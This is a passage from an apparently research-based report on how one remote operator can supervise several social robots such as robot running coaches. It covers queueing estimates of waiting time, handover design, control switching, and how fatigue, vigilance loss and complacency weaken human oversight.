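A system can make therapists' work easier even if it doesn't reduce the number of staff needed. Cao and colleagues interviewed four therapists who had worked with the clinic system for about six months on average. The therapists said that the automatic detection of children's behaviour reduced their burden. They rated the system 4.1 out of 5 for usefulness and 3.8 for being easy to learn, though individual ratings for ease of learning ran from 2 to 5. They also wanted more accurate recognition, a simpler screen and less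 complicated technology. This is weak evidence about workload, because all four therapists had been part of the project and the questionnaire did not measure workload as the NASA-TLX does. Cao and colleagues also include a graph of the therapist's workload falling as the robot learns, but it shows what they expected to happen.

The robot might still be worth its cost if the extra engagement lasts and the children learn more. A clinic could then justify using two adults on the grounds that the therapy is better, but not that it saves money.

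One way to reduce staffing would be to share a supervisor between rooms. If one supervisor looked after *k* rooms, each with its own robot, child and therapist at the table, there would be 1 + 1/*k* adults per child, or 1.25 with four rooms. This ratio gets closer to 1 as the supervisor takes on more rooms but never falls below it, so sharing alone can't make robot therapy need fewer staff than one-to-one therapy without a robot. That would also require the therapist at the table to leave or look after several children at once.

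## One operator on call for several robots

On-call supervision lets one person look after several robots, but only if each robot works well enough alone most of the time.

Suppose an instructor is on call for eight robot coaches in eight gyms, and a runner mumbles something one of the robots can't interpret. The robot's request for help then goes through these steps.

1. The software detects the trouble, for example because it has failed twice to understand the runner.
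2. It sends the instructor a request. Meanwhile, the robot does something harmless, such as telling the runner to keep an easy pace.
3. If the instructor is busy with another robot, the request joins a queue.
4. When its turn comes, the instructor opens the video and works out who the runner is, how far the session has got and what went wrong.
5. The instructor chooses an action, speaks through the robot or changes the plan for the rest of the session.
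6. The instructor hands back control. The software needs a record of what happened in between, or the robot may ask something that the runner has just answered.

### What makes a robot ask for help

*Field Trial of a Networked Robot at a Train Station* (Shiomi, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2011) describes an early system of this kind. A humanoid robot greeted passengers and gave directions to 38 nearby places. Its speech recogniser had a vocabulary of only about 100 words, so the robot often needed help.

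The robot asked for help if a motor overloaded, if a touch sensor kept reacting for more than five seconds, or if it heard a phrase such as "That's not right". It also asked for help if the sequence of its own actions showed signs of trouble, such as offering directions and getting no answer. When it asked, a sphere on the operator's screen turned red. The operator listened to the passenger and picked the right response, such as directions to the bus stop. The robot went back to working alone when that passenger had finished.

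Kawahara, Muramatsu and colleagues (2021), in *Semi-autonomous avatar enabling unconstrained parallel conversations*, built software that mostly listens while a user talks, as volunteers in Japan do for older people. It called in the operator if the user had been silent for ten seconds, if more than half of its own replies in the past minute seemed unsuitable, or if the user seemed to have lost interest. Silence is easy to detect, but the other two triggers depended on trained models that were right only 68.4% and 70.0% of the time.

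### Catching up with a conversation

An operator who joins a conversation halfway through has to catch up quickly. Kawahara and colleagues gave the operator ten seconds' notice and the reason for the switch, and highlighted the names of people and places in the transcript.

In *Simultaneous Dialogue Services Using Multiple Semiautonomous Robots in Multiple Locations*, Sakai, Kawata and colleagues (2024) used a second robot to help the operator catch up on the conversation. Two small robots sat together in a booth and asked a visitor about an aquarium. When the operator was about to take over one of them, the other said something like "I'm glad that you like white tigers as I do" and asked its partner to suggest a suitable souvenir. This gave the operator a summary and a cue for the first sentence, in a form that sounded to the visitor like the two robots chatting.

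Later, when the operator wanted to mention the price, they could press a button to make the second robot ask how much the item cost. *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* (2026) describes a similar pair, in which the operator of one robot can press a button to have an autonomous robot support them.

Helping an operator catch up faster may shorten each visit to a robot without reducing mistakes. In *Active Telepresence Assistance for Supervisory Control*, Valiton, Baez and colleagues had 14 volunteers supervise a nursing robot that was sorting cups. The volunteers approved or rejected each action, and the researchers had planted errors for them to find. When software steered the camera for them, they decided faster but were not significantly better at spotting errors, though a study this small could have missed a modest improvement.

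### How many robots one person can serve

Roboticists call the number of robots that one operator can serve before some of them must wait the fan-out. The usual formula is

*N* = *NT*/*IT* + 1,

where *NT* (neglect time) is how long a robot works acceptably without attention and *IT* (interaction time) is how long the operator needs to serve it. While one robot works alone for *NT*, the operator has time to serve *NT*/*IT* others. The 1 is for the robot that is working alone.

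If each robot coach runs for 5 minutes between problems and each problem takes the operator 30 seconds, the operator can serve 300/30 = 10 other robots while one runs on its own, so the fan-out is 11. The 30 seconds must include the time the operator spends catching up on the session and handing control back to the robot.

The train station robot needed its operator for 25% of the trial. Its neglect time (*NT*) was therefore three times its interaction time (*IT*), which gives a fan-out of four. Shiomi and colleagues hoped that a few operators would eventually control hundreds of robots. One operator could serve 100 robots only if each needed help no more than 1% of the time.

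### What happens when requests overlap

The formula assumes that each robot needs help just as the operator finishes with the previous one. In practice, three runners may need help in the same minute and none in the next five. Some robots then have to wait, even when the operator is supervising fewer robots than the fan-out.

Queueing theory can estimate the wait. Our example has eight robots, again with an average of 5 minutes between problems and 30 seconds per visit. We assume that both times vary exponentially, so a working robot is equally likely to hit a problem in any given second, however long it has been running, and most visits are short but a few are long. This is a finite-source queue because only eight robots can request help, and a robot that is already waiting can't send another request.

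The first thing to calculate is how often the operator has nothing to do. With *r* = *IT*/*NT* = 0.1, that share of the time is

*P*₀ = 1 / (1 + 8*r* + 8·7·*r*² + 8·7·6·*r*³ + … + 8!·*r*⁸) ≈ 0.34.

The operator is therefore busy 66% of the time. Each visit takes 30 seconds, so the operator finishes one about every 45 seconds, and each of the eight robots gets a visit about every 363 seconds. In that time, each robot works for 300 seconds, waits about 33 seconds for the operator, and is served for 30.

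If the operator is tired or the problems are harder, each visit might take 45 seconds. The operator is then busy 84% of the time, and each robot gets a visit every 428 seconds. Subtracting 300 and 45 seconds leaves a wait of about 83 seconds. The visits are 50% longer, but the wait is two and a half times as long because each robot also waits through other robots' longer visits.

| Number of robots | Average wait with 30-second visits | Average wait with 45-second visits |
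|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 4 | 10 seconds | 22 seconds |
| 8 | 33 seconds | 83 seconds |
| 11 | 64 seconds | 170 seconds |

At the theoretical fan-out of 11 robots per operator, a robot would wait more than a minute on average. To keep the average wait to 10 seconds, a service could assign the operator only four robots, which would leave the operator idle about 65% of the time.

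Waits also vary widely around the average. With eight robots and 30-second visits, about 41% of requests get an immediate answer, and the rest wait 55 seconds on average.

Sakai and colleagues suggest working out how many booths an operator can handle with the Erlang C formula, which call centres use for staffing. The formula assumes that requests arrive at the same rate however many are already waiting. That is reasonable for a call centre with thousands of customers, but for these eight robots it would give an average wait of 120 seconds, compared with 33 seconds from the finite-source version, which suits a small group better.

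### Waiting in a conversation

A floor-cleaning robot stuck under a chair loses 33 seconds of cleaning and then continues where it stopped. Waiting takes up about 9% of its time, and the owner can make up for this by letting it run slightly longer.

Someone talking to a robot won't pause like this. Going by the figures in Holler et al. (2016), a 33-second wait is more than a hundred times as long as the usual gap between speakers. The user may repeat the question, lose track of the conversation or leave. A runner at 8 km/h covers more than 70 metres in that time. Praise for the last sprint is out of date by then, and a runner in pain may be worse off.

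In *Field trial for simultaneous teleoperation of mobile social robots*, Glas, Kanda and colleagues (2009) used this difference to divide the operator's attention. Their robots both talked and drove around, and the system treated conversation as needing a real-time response, while navigation could wait.

Robots can also make a delay easier to tolerate. Kawahara and colleagues say a system should keep chatting if the operator isn't free yet. Zheng, Glas and colleagues (2013), in *Supervisory control of multiple social robots for navigation*, found that people were more tolerant of a slow-moving robot if it talked to them on the way. A robot coach could fill a half-minute wait by talking about the next interval, provided the request isn't urgent.

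Urgent requests could go to the front of the queue, but with eight robots they would still wait about 18 seconds on average if the operator finished the current visit first. Letting them interrupt the visit would remove most of that wait but leave another user in mid-conversation. It is safer for the robot to act before anyone answers. If a runner reports chest pain, the robot should tell them to stop, alert gym staff, and then call the remote instructor.

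### Trials with several social robots

Researchers in Japan have done much of the work on sharing an operator between social robots. In *Simultaneous teleoperation of multiple social robots* (2008), Glas and colleagues described a system that let one operator handle up to four robots, all talking with users, by controlling one while monitoring the others. A 2009 field trial used four mobile robots in a shopping arcade.

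Listening is particularly difficult because an operator can hardly follow four conversations at once, even if they can glance across four video feeds. *Teleoperation of Multiple Social Robots* (Glas, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) partly addresses this with "proactive timing control", which automatically spaces out the robots' demands on the operator. For example, a robot coach might delay an open question, such as how the runner slept, until the instructor is free to help with the answer.

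The fan-out formula also depends on what counts as working "acceptably". Zheng, Glas and colleagues (2011), in *How many social robots can one operator control?*, proposed customer satisfaction as a measure. They modelled the operator and the robots, calculated the fan-out and simulated the team's performance before putting robots in a shopping mall. A gym could do the same with a few weeks of its request logs, but it would also need to ask the runners whether they were satisfied.

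Sakai and colleagues give the clearest numbers, from a 13-day trial in November 2021 at Nifrel, an aquarium in Osaka. One operator at a time covered two booths, each with two robots. The robots found out what a visitor liked, then either the operator recommended a souvenir through one of them or the robots recommended one themselves from a template. The two operators had never worked at the aquarium.

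On the days when an operator was available, visitors completed 366 conversations and the operator joined 286 of them (78%). In 194 cases, both booths were occupied and the operator had finished the first recommendation. The operator started the second in 148 of these (76%). The others failed because of technical trouble, such as an unstable network, or because the operator couldn't start again quickly enough.

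The fan-out formula would have predicted fewer problems. A whole conversation averaged 359 seconds, and the operator's part took about 81 seconds from request to handback. The robots worked alone for the remaining 278 seconds or so, which gives a fan-out of 278/81 + 1, or roughly four booths. Even in the busiest hour, with 17 conversations, joining every one would have taken the operator only 23 minutes.

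The operator had enough time overall, but that didn't help when both visitors needed a recommendation at once. The robots waited only a limited time before making the recommendation themselves. A robot coach's chances to help can be just as short, so an operator may miss many of them without being especially busy.

Sakai and colleagues analysed questionnaires from 391 visitors. Those who had talked with an operator were keener to buy the souvenir and more willing to recommend the robots to a friend. However, they were not significantly more satisfied, and they didn't feel the robots understood them better. The researchers think people enjoyed talking to a robot and having their photo taken regardless of who recommended the souvenir.

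There are two reasons to be careful with the comparison. When an operator couldn't manage a conversation, the researchers switched it to the autonomous condition, so the favourable ratings seem to describe visits where the operator joined in time. Visitors also answered questions for about 104 seconds before the operator's recommendation, compared with 203 seconds before the robots' own. Longer questioning went with lower ratings for naturalness, so some of the operator's advantage may have come from cutting the questions short.

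Kawahara and colleagues tested their listening software with 18 students. Half talked to it in threes with one operator on call, and the other half had no operator. Students with an operator rated it higher for understanding, smoothness and satisfaction. The pilot was small, and the students saw still pictures instead of robots. The researchers eventually want to automate 80% of each conversation so that one person can serve five users, which is what the fan-out formula gives when *NT* is four times *IT*. But that operator would be busy all the time, and if two users needed help at once, one would have to wait.

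*Parallel avatar long-term experiment using multiple robotic avatars* (Kawaguchi, Barbareschi and colleagues, 2023) describes a month-long trial in a Tokyo café, where people who have difficulty leaving home because of illness or disability served customers through several robots at once. Involving these operators is part of the service's purpose, so it can be worthwhile even if it saves no labour.

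None of these trials involved coaching, and the conversations typically lasted minutes. When a robot coaches the same runner over 27 sessions, the operator has more history to catch up on, and the robot's mistakes can affect later sessions.

### Giving robots longer tasks

An operator can serve more robots by giving each of them more to do at a time. Senft, Hagenow and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Task-Level Authoring for Remote Robot Teleoperation*, with 18 people controlling a robot arm over the internet. In task-level authoring, the operator looks at the scene, puts together a short plan from ready-made actions, and looks again after the robot has carried it out. With one plan, for example, the operator could have the arm loosen four screws and move each to a tray.

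The volunteers also used a point-and-click interface, which took one action at a time, and another where they typed coordinates. They had 15 minutes with each. Task-level authoring, which 14 of the 18 volunteers preferred, gave the longest periods of autonomy, about 26 seconds longer on average than point-and-click. With point-and-click, some lost their place and forgot to loosen a screw.

Task-level authoring didn't significantly reduce workload or improve task scores compared with point-and-click. Both had very low workload scores (14 and 11), so there may have been little to reduce. Some volunteers used the free time to drink water, and one messaged a friend. The study didn't test whether they could have used that time to run a second robot.

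For a robot coach, the equivalent would be a plan such as "for the next three intervals, encourage gently, don't joke, and check how the runner feels during each walk". Wang and colleagues describe systems in which a language model turns an operator's high-level command into detailed robot actions. With such a system, an instructor could probably give the plan in one spoken sentence.

The gain from a longer plan depends on how long the plan takes to give. If eight robot coaches could work for 10 minutes instead of 5, with visits still taking 30 seconds, the average wait would fall from 33 seconds to 13. But if doubling the plan's length also doubles the time it takes to give, the fan-out stays at 11 and the average wait doubles to 65 seconds, because robots queue behind longer visits.

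Halving each visit to 15 seconds gives the same fan-out as doubling the time between visits (21 in both cases), but it cuts the wait further, to about 7 seconds. In a service where people are waiting, it therefore makes sense to speed up handovers first.

Long plans also work better when the situation stays the same while the robot follows them, as it does when the robot is handling a screw. A runner may tire or get bored after the first interval, so a robot coach needs a rule for abandoning the plan and asking again.

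### Letting either side change who is in control

So far, control has changed when the robot requested help and the operator responded. It can also change because the operator notices something or because the software rates the operator's performance as poor. Roboticists call a system mixed-initiative if either the operator or the software can start a change of control, and human-initiative if only the operator can.

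Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, compared the two with wheeled robots that searched buildings. Each operator controlled one robot, either by driving it with a joypad or by letting it navigate on its own. In the mixed-initiative version, the software switched between these modes if the robot made much less progress than expected. An alarm, a spoken message and an on-screen note alerted the operator to the switch.

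Sixteen volunteers tried mixed initiative in simulation. To make the task harder, the researchers added noise to the robot's sensor at some points and gave the operator puzzles at others. The volunteers finished the course in 374 seconds on average with mixed initiative, compared with 419 under human initiative, and their average NASA-TLX workload score was 33 instead of 44. But they had done the human-initiative runs seven months earlier, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

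A second experiment used a real robot and 12 people, and varied the order of the conditions so that practice would not favour any one condition.

| Real robot, 12 operators | Driving by joypad only | Human initiative | Mixed initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to finish | 366 seconds | 328 seconds | 350 seconds |
| Average NASA-TLX score | 39 | 26 | 30 |
| Average number of switches | None | 9.1 | 15.1 |

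Human initiative was significantly faster than driving by joypad alone, but mixed initiative did not differ significantly in speed from either. Chiou and colleagues think this was because the operator and the software were competing for control. The switch counts fit this explanation. On average, the software started only 3.4 of the 15.1 switches, and the operators switched more often themselves than they did when the software couldn't switch. Runs with more switches by the software also took longer, although the software may have stepped in more often when a run was already going badly.

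A conflict over control would be worse in a conversation, because the user would hear it. An instructor might be calming an upset runner when the software classifies the situation as normal again and has the robot announce the next sprint. The three Japanese systems with an operator on call handle this risk differently.

| System | What brings the operator in | What ends the operator's turn |
|---|---|---|
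| Shiomi and colleagues, train station | The robot detects trouble | The passenger's conversation ends |
| Kawahara and colleagues, listening | The software decides, once a minute | The software's next decision |
| Sakai and colleagues, souvenirs | The operator presses a button | The operator presses another button |

A robot coach is probably safest when it can ask for help, the operator can take over at any time, and only the operator can return control to the robot. The software could still remind an operator who forgets. Moving the operator between robots automatically, as in the listening system, makes better use of staff time but risks leaving a user at a bad moment.

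### When a robot doesn't know it is wrong

This arrangement depends on the robot detecting when it needs help. Kawahara and colleagues point out that many AI systems can't recognise their own errors. A robot that hears nothing can detect the failure, but one that mishears "my knee hurts" as "my knee's all right" has a clear answer and no reason to call the operator.

The station robot asked for help in 84.7% of the situations where it needed to. If the eight coaches asked at the same rate, each hour they would send the operator about 79 requests and fail to report another 14 problems.

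Users don't reliably make up for this. Shiomi and colleagues observe that people who get a wrong answer from a robot mostly walk away without complaining. A runner who follows bad advice may not realise it was bad. The listening software counts the replies that seem unsuitable over a minute, so one hurtful remark among several good ones would not trigger a request, even if the software judged every reply correctly.

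Missing information can also make an alarm useless. The treadmill coach's heart-rate figure was capped, for example, so an alarm based on it couldn't have distinguished a hard run from a dangerously fast pulse.

Worse, unreported mistakes make the service look more efficient. If an update caused the eight coaches to overlook half of the problems they used to report, the request log would show each robot working for 10 minutes between problems. The calculated fan-out would rise from 11 to 21, and the average wait would fall from 33 seconds to 13. The operator would have less to do, but the runners would get worse coaching. *NT* should measure how long a robot works acceptably, but the request log records only how long it works without asking for help.

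If the robots asked for help more readily, the operator would catch some of these mistakes but would also get more false alarms. If each robot asked twice as often and false alarms took as long to handle as real problems, the average wait would rise to about 78 seconds. A service could avoid some of this extra waiting by making the robots sensitive only to signs of serious trouble, such as pain, falls or distress, and tolerating misheard small talk.

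Triggers that don't depend on the robot's assessment also help. Runners could have a button that calls the instructor directly, and a separate heart-rate monitor could sound an alarm without going through the coaching software. The operator could also check on robots that haven't sent an alert.

With eight robots and 30-second visits, the operator has about 20 free minutes an hour for such checks, or two and a half minutes per robot. That covers 4% of each robot's time, so the operator would see only about one brief mistake in 25. But by choosing robots and moments at random, the operator could gradually estimate how often the robots go wrong without asking for help.

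## How fatigue and long monitoring weaken oversight

Checking on a robot helps only if the operator notices what is wrong. After hours of watching, an instructor may miss a robot coach's bad advice even while looking straight at the screen. People tend to call such lapses fatigue, a word that covers four processes with different causes.

- Tiredness from continuous control: an operator who has chosen the robot's actions for hours becomes slower or less careful.
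- The vigilance decrement: an operator watching for rare problems detects fewer of them, or responds more slowly, as the watch goes on.
- Automation complacency: an operator who has come to expect the robot to be right checks it less.
- Loss of the situation: an operator who hasn't followed events closely has to take over without understanding what is going on.

An operator can have any of these problems without the others. Someone who has just started a shift may be complacent about a robot that worked well all last week. An exhausted therapist who has run a whole session by hand will still know what happened in it. The problems also need different remedies. A break helps a tired operator, but the operator then has to catch up on what they missed.

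### Tiredness from continuous control

A person controlling a robot by hand must constantly listen, choose and respond. Tired people rarely stop altogether, but they may concentrate on the main task and neglect the rest. Frederic Bartlett's *Fatigue Following Highly Skilled Work* (1943) gave the classic description of this pattern in pilots flying a mock cockpit in Cambridge. As they tired, the pilots tolerated larger errors and forgot peripheral instruments such as the fuel gauge.

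The operator of a robot coach might similarly keep the conversation going but stop looking at the runner's heart rate. This lapse would be hard to spot in the robot's log, because the robot would still be making sensible, well-timed remarks.

Operators also gain practice over time, which counteracts the effects of fatigue. For instance, the operator in Senft and colleagues' school study found her work easier by the end. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare the first and last hours of the same shift, preferably with operators who already know the system well.

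### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, radar operators on British aircraft missed more German submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and he built a laboratory version of the job. In his Clock Test, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, a pointer moved one step around a blank face every second. Volunteers had to report when it skipped a step, which happened twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in every 100 movements.

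Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour of a two-hour watch and then more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on tank crews. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, includes results from three laboratories that used watches of up to two hours. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one laboratory and from around 70% to just over 50% in the other two.

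*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that most of the decline usually occurs in the first 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half in the first 15. Performance can also drop within three minutes, as it does in a task described in *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025), where people watch a stream of pictures and report those that stay up for 1.12 seconds instead of 0.8.

A Couch to 5km session lasts about half an hour, so most of the decline in an instructor's attention could happen in a single run. Supervision would then be weakest in the last few minutes, when the runner is most tired.

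Psychologists disagree about why performance declines during long monitoring. Some think the monotony makes the mind wander, while others think monitoring is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than the person can restore them. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) argued for the second view in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*. They cited ultrasound measurements of blood flow in the brain that linked the decline to a change in available resources. People also reported feeling less engaged and more distressed after monitoring, especially when the task was difficult.

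Grier et al. (2003) likewise describe monitoring as demanding and often stressful. Early boredom theories had trouble explaining this, but *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out that newer theories of mind-wandering can. Both explanations may be partly right. Either way, a gym shouldn't count time spent watching a robot that is working well as a rest from operating one.

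Laboratory tasks are duller than most supervision, and it's unclear how well their results apply to richer displays. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports conflicting experiments. When people watched three displays at once, performance began to fall almost immediately. In other experiments, people monitored between six and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, though they missed many signals throughout. An instructor on call for eight robots might therefore perform no worse in the third hour than in the first, but miss many signals the whole time.

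### Why missed errors can double

Signal detection theory distinguishes two possible reasons why a gym instructor starts missing more of the robot's errors. The falling detection rate alone doesn't show which one applies. Each time the robot proposes an action, the instructor forms an impression of how wrong it seems and refuses it if it seems wrong enough. Bad proposals seem more wrong on average, but some good proposals seem more wrong than some bad ones.

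Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the average impressions of good and bad proposals, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is how wrong a proposal has to seem before the instructor refuses it. If both kinds of impression follow normal distributions with the same spread, and we measure *c* from the average good proposal, then

share of bad proposals caught = Φ(*d*′ − *c*)

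share of good proposals refused = 1 − Φ(*c*),

where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*.

As an illustration, suppose an instructor wrongly refuses 5% of good proposals, which means that *c* is about 1.645. With a sensitivity of 2.5, the instructor catches Φ(0.855), or 80%, of the bad proposals. If sensitivity falls to 1.8 and the false alarm rate stays at 5%, the instructor catches only Φ(0.155), or 56%. This moderate loss of sensitivity more than doubles the share of bad proposals missed, from 20% to 44%.

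The instructor could miss just as many bad proposals for other reasons. Sensitivity might stay at 2.5 while the instructor becomes more reluctant to refuse anything. Or the instructor might judge as well as ever but look away 30% of the time. The table compares these possibilities over eight half-hour sessions in which the robot makes a proposal every 30 seconds. We assume that 24 of the 480 proposals are bad.

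| State of the instructor | Bad proposals missed, out of 24 | Good proposals refused, out of 456 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 5 (20%) | 23 (5%) |
| Less able to tell good from bad | 11 (44%) | 23 (5%) |
| More reluctant to refuse | 11 (44%) | 4 (1%) |
| Looking away 30% of the time | 11 (44%) | 16 (3.5%) |

Only the last column distinguishes the three tired instructors. A gym rarely has that information, because someone would have to go back over the refused proposals and decide which were good. Even then, lapses are easy to misread. Applying the formulas to the last row gives a sensitivity of about 2.0 and a stricter criterion, although the instructor's judgement hadn't changed.

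Researchers have argued about these explanations since the 1960s. *The vigilance decrement* discusses a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, which covered 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that many modern vigilance tasks are so easy that people make hardly any false alarms from the start. When people then become more reluctant to respond, their false alarm rate can hardly fall further, so their calculated sensitivity falls even if their actual sensitivity hasn't.

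To test this, Thomson and colleagues had people watch for words naming four-legged animals, and tempted some of them with names of animals without four legs. When they looked only at responses to these names and to the real targets, people had become more reluctant to respond but no less able to tell the two apart. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored much of the earlier evidence. A 2021 study by McCarley and Yamani then found signs of all three causes. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that later studies using the same method have confirmed only the reluctance and the lapses.

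These problems are probably easier to correct than lost sensitivity, which would be hard to restore without rest or a clearer display. An instructor who has become reluctant to overrule the robot may only need a reminder of how often it is wrong, and one who keeps looking away could respond to a sound.

The pace of the work also matters. In a 1979 analysis, Raja Parasuraman concluded that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and people have to compare each one with a standard they hold in memory. An earlier version of the analysis had defined quickly as at least one event every 2.5 seconds. One robot coach proposing an action every 30 seconds is far slower than that, but an instructor who had to approve the proposals of 12 such coaches would get one every 2.5 seconds on average. See and colleagues later found losses of sensitivity in a wider range of tasks.

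### Automation complacency

Checking can also weaken when the operator isn't tired. Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh showed this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). In 30-minute sessions of a simple flight simulation, volunteers steered, managed the fuel and had to catch any faults that an automated monitoring system missed.

The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and switched between high and low every 10 minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, those with the constant system were much worse at noticing its failures than the others. But when volunteers had nothing else to do, they noticed failures very efficiently with either system.

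That last result distinguishes complacency from the vigilance decrement. Mackworth's volunteers got worse at a single task, whereas complacency develops when other tasks compete for attention and the automated one seems safe to neglect. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the evidence in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't remove it. An instructor who is stretching with one runner while a robot coach warms up the next is in the kind of situation that produces complacency.

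Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki disputed the term "complacency" in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). An operator with several things to watch should look less often at whatever rarely fails, and will sometimes miss a failure as a result. They argued that a missed failure doesn't by itself prove complacency, because operators are complacent only if they check less often than an ideal observer would.

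The objection matters for robot coaches because runners may hear fewer bad remarks from a better robot even if its supervisor is less attentive. Suppose a robot coach proposes 1,000 remarks, 100 of them bad, and the instructor catches 80% of the bad ones. Runners hear the other 20. If an update cuts the bad proposals to 20 and the instructor relaxes and catches only 56% of them, runners hear about nine. If the instructor stopped checking entirely, they would hear all 20, the same number as before the update.

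This assumes that the remaining errors are no more serious. An update might remove most of the bad jokes but none of the cases where the robot tells an injured runner to speed up. The instructor would then have become less careful about the most serious errors, so it makes sense to count those separately.

### Losing track of the situation

An operator who takes over from a robot needs to know what it was doing and why. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Volunteers solved car navigation problems with a computer adviser whose role ranged from none to making every decision. The adviser then failed, and the volunteers had to continue without it.

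Volunteers who had worked under full automation took longer to decide after it failed than those who had worked by hand. They noticed the facts about as well but understood less of what they meant. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the switch from active to passive thinking. Volunteers who had kept some part in the decisions were less affected.

An instructor who takes over from a robot coach might similarly see that the runner is moving at 7 km/h with a heart rate of 150, but not know that the runner slowed down after feeling a twinge. Reassured by both numbers, the instructor might encourage the runner to speed up.

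A vigilance decrement can cause an operator to lose track of what a robot is doing. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* describes how drivers of automated cars are likely to stop monitoring the road and do something else when their vigilance drops. But an operator can also lose track while doing the job as required. An instructor on call for eight robots isn't supposed to follow every session, and so faces this problem at each request for help.

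The effect may be weaker among professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning tested licensed nuclear plant operators in realistic simulators and did not find the trade-off that laboratory research had predicted. Trained operators may know their plant well enough to reconstruct what the automation has been doing. A physiotherapist can probably do some of this with a standard exercise programme, but can't work out what a user said five minutes ago.

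### What studies of robot operators have measured

Recent experiments with robot operators mostly measured workload over minutes rather than fatigue over hours. They are still useful because heavy workloads are tiring and because a service needs a way to tell when an operator is struggling.

*Performance metrics outperform physiological indicators in robotic teleoperation workload assessment* (Odoh, Landowska and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways to measure an operator's workload. Thirty-five people used a robot arm to move a ring along a wire without letting the two touch, while listening to spoken digits. In the hardest version, they also had to say whether each digit matched the one three places earlier. Each trial lasted a minute.

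Skin conductance and pulse rate differed slightly depending on whether people were controlling the arm, but didn't vary with the difficulty of the memory task. The arm's average speed, however, fell from 3.6 to 3.0 centimetres per second between the easiest and hardest versions of the task, and its average power fell from 1.93 to 1.45 watts. The number of times the ring touched the wire didn't change significantly, so people seem to have coped by slowing down.

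These are differences between averages, and speeds varied widely. If speeds followed a normal distribution, a random easy minute would be faster than a random hard one only about 60% of the time. A practical system would have to compare each operator's speed over a longer period with their usual speed. For a social robot, the equivalent measure might be how long the operator takes to reply or how many proposals go unanswered.

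The volunteers' own ratings of mental effort distinguished all four levels of difficulty, which neither the sensors nor the arm's movement did. The volunteers knew which version they were doing, which probably helped. Still, a service could easily ask operators every hour how hard they are working.

Letting a robot control its own movements can lower the operator's workload considerably. In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) had 16 people collect rocks with a simulated arm. Participants either steered the arm with a joystick or looked at a rock or a place to put it and pressed a button, after which the arm completed the action on its own.

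| | Joystick | Gaze and button |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per rock | 47.7 seconds | 18.4 seconds |
| Average NASA-TLX score (unweighted) | 32.5 | 18.3 |
| Rocks placed correctly in a small target | 94% | 88% |

People also had to respond to spoken alerts, such as a warning of low oxygen. They responded about equally fast and accurately in both modes, but the alerts slowed the main task less when the arm moved by itself.

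These results don't show that supervisors stay alert. A trial took only a minute or two, and an alert came every 8 to 15 seconds, far more often than the skips in Mackworth's test. People also chose every target themselves, so they had no time to become passive. A closer parallel in robot coaching would be an instructor who taps "praise" and leaves the speech and gestures to the software. The NASA-TLX scores suggest that this is easier than controlling every movement, but they don't cover an hour of watching a robot choose its own remarks.

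Assistance can also add to the work. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), 30 people, split into three groups of ten, controlled two robot arms. One group worked without help. In the second, software took over an arm according to fixed rules about the task. In the third, it took over when it detected signs of stress, frustration, tiredness or sadness in the operator's face, pulse and movements.

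On the first task, putting blocks in a cup, the unassisted group rated their mental workload at 4.3 out of 10, compared with 5.9 and 6.2 in the assisted groups. On the second, harder task, the ratings were 7.4, 7.9 and 8.0, respectively. Liang and colleagues think people needed time to get used to an arm that sometimes moved by itself. The smaller gap on the second task fits this explanation, but the tasks differed and the groups were small, so the trend is only suggestive.

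Some operators concentrated so hard on the camera view that they missed the pop-up messages announcing that the software was about to help. They and the software then briefly worked against each other. A robot coach that announces its next remark on a tablet would have the same problem whenever the instructor is watching the runner.

### How far the findings apply to social robots

Few of these measurements come from people who hold conversations through a robot. The closest examples are Miniota and colleagues' five-minute conversations and the 45-minute therapy sessions at Fine Art Miracles, which are too short to show how an operator performs in the sixth hour of a shift.

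Bolarinwa, Eimontaite and colleagues (2021) studied a task closer to care work in *Assessing the Role of Gaze Tracking in Optimizing Humans-In-The-Loop Telerobotic Operation*. Volunteers steered a robot arm to empty a jar while talking with a researcher who played the person receiving care. Bolarinwa and colleagues point out that remote carers would have to handle the arm and be good company at the same time. But each volunteer's session lasted only an hour, and volunteers rested after every attempt so that fatigue would not affect the results.

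The findings about attention probably apply fairly well to social robots. An operator listening for distress or watching for a skipped step is waiting for something rare, and can become complacent about a robot's remarks just as they can about an engine gauge. The findings about physical effort apply much less, because pressing buttons on a tablet is light work.

The experiments with robot arms provide no evidence about the emotional strain of working with distressed users. An operator who has just calmed a frightened child may need time to recover even if the work was slow and the workload rating low. The NASA-TLX has a scale for frustration but none for sadness or worry about the user. A clinic that plans full-day shifts should therefore ask operators about emotional strain separately and compare their answers from the first and last sessions of the day.

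### Breaks and rotation

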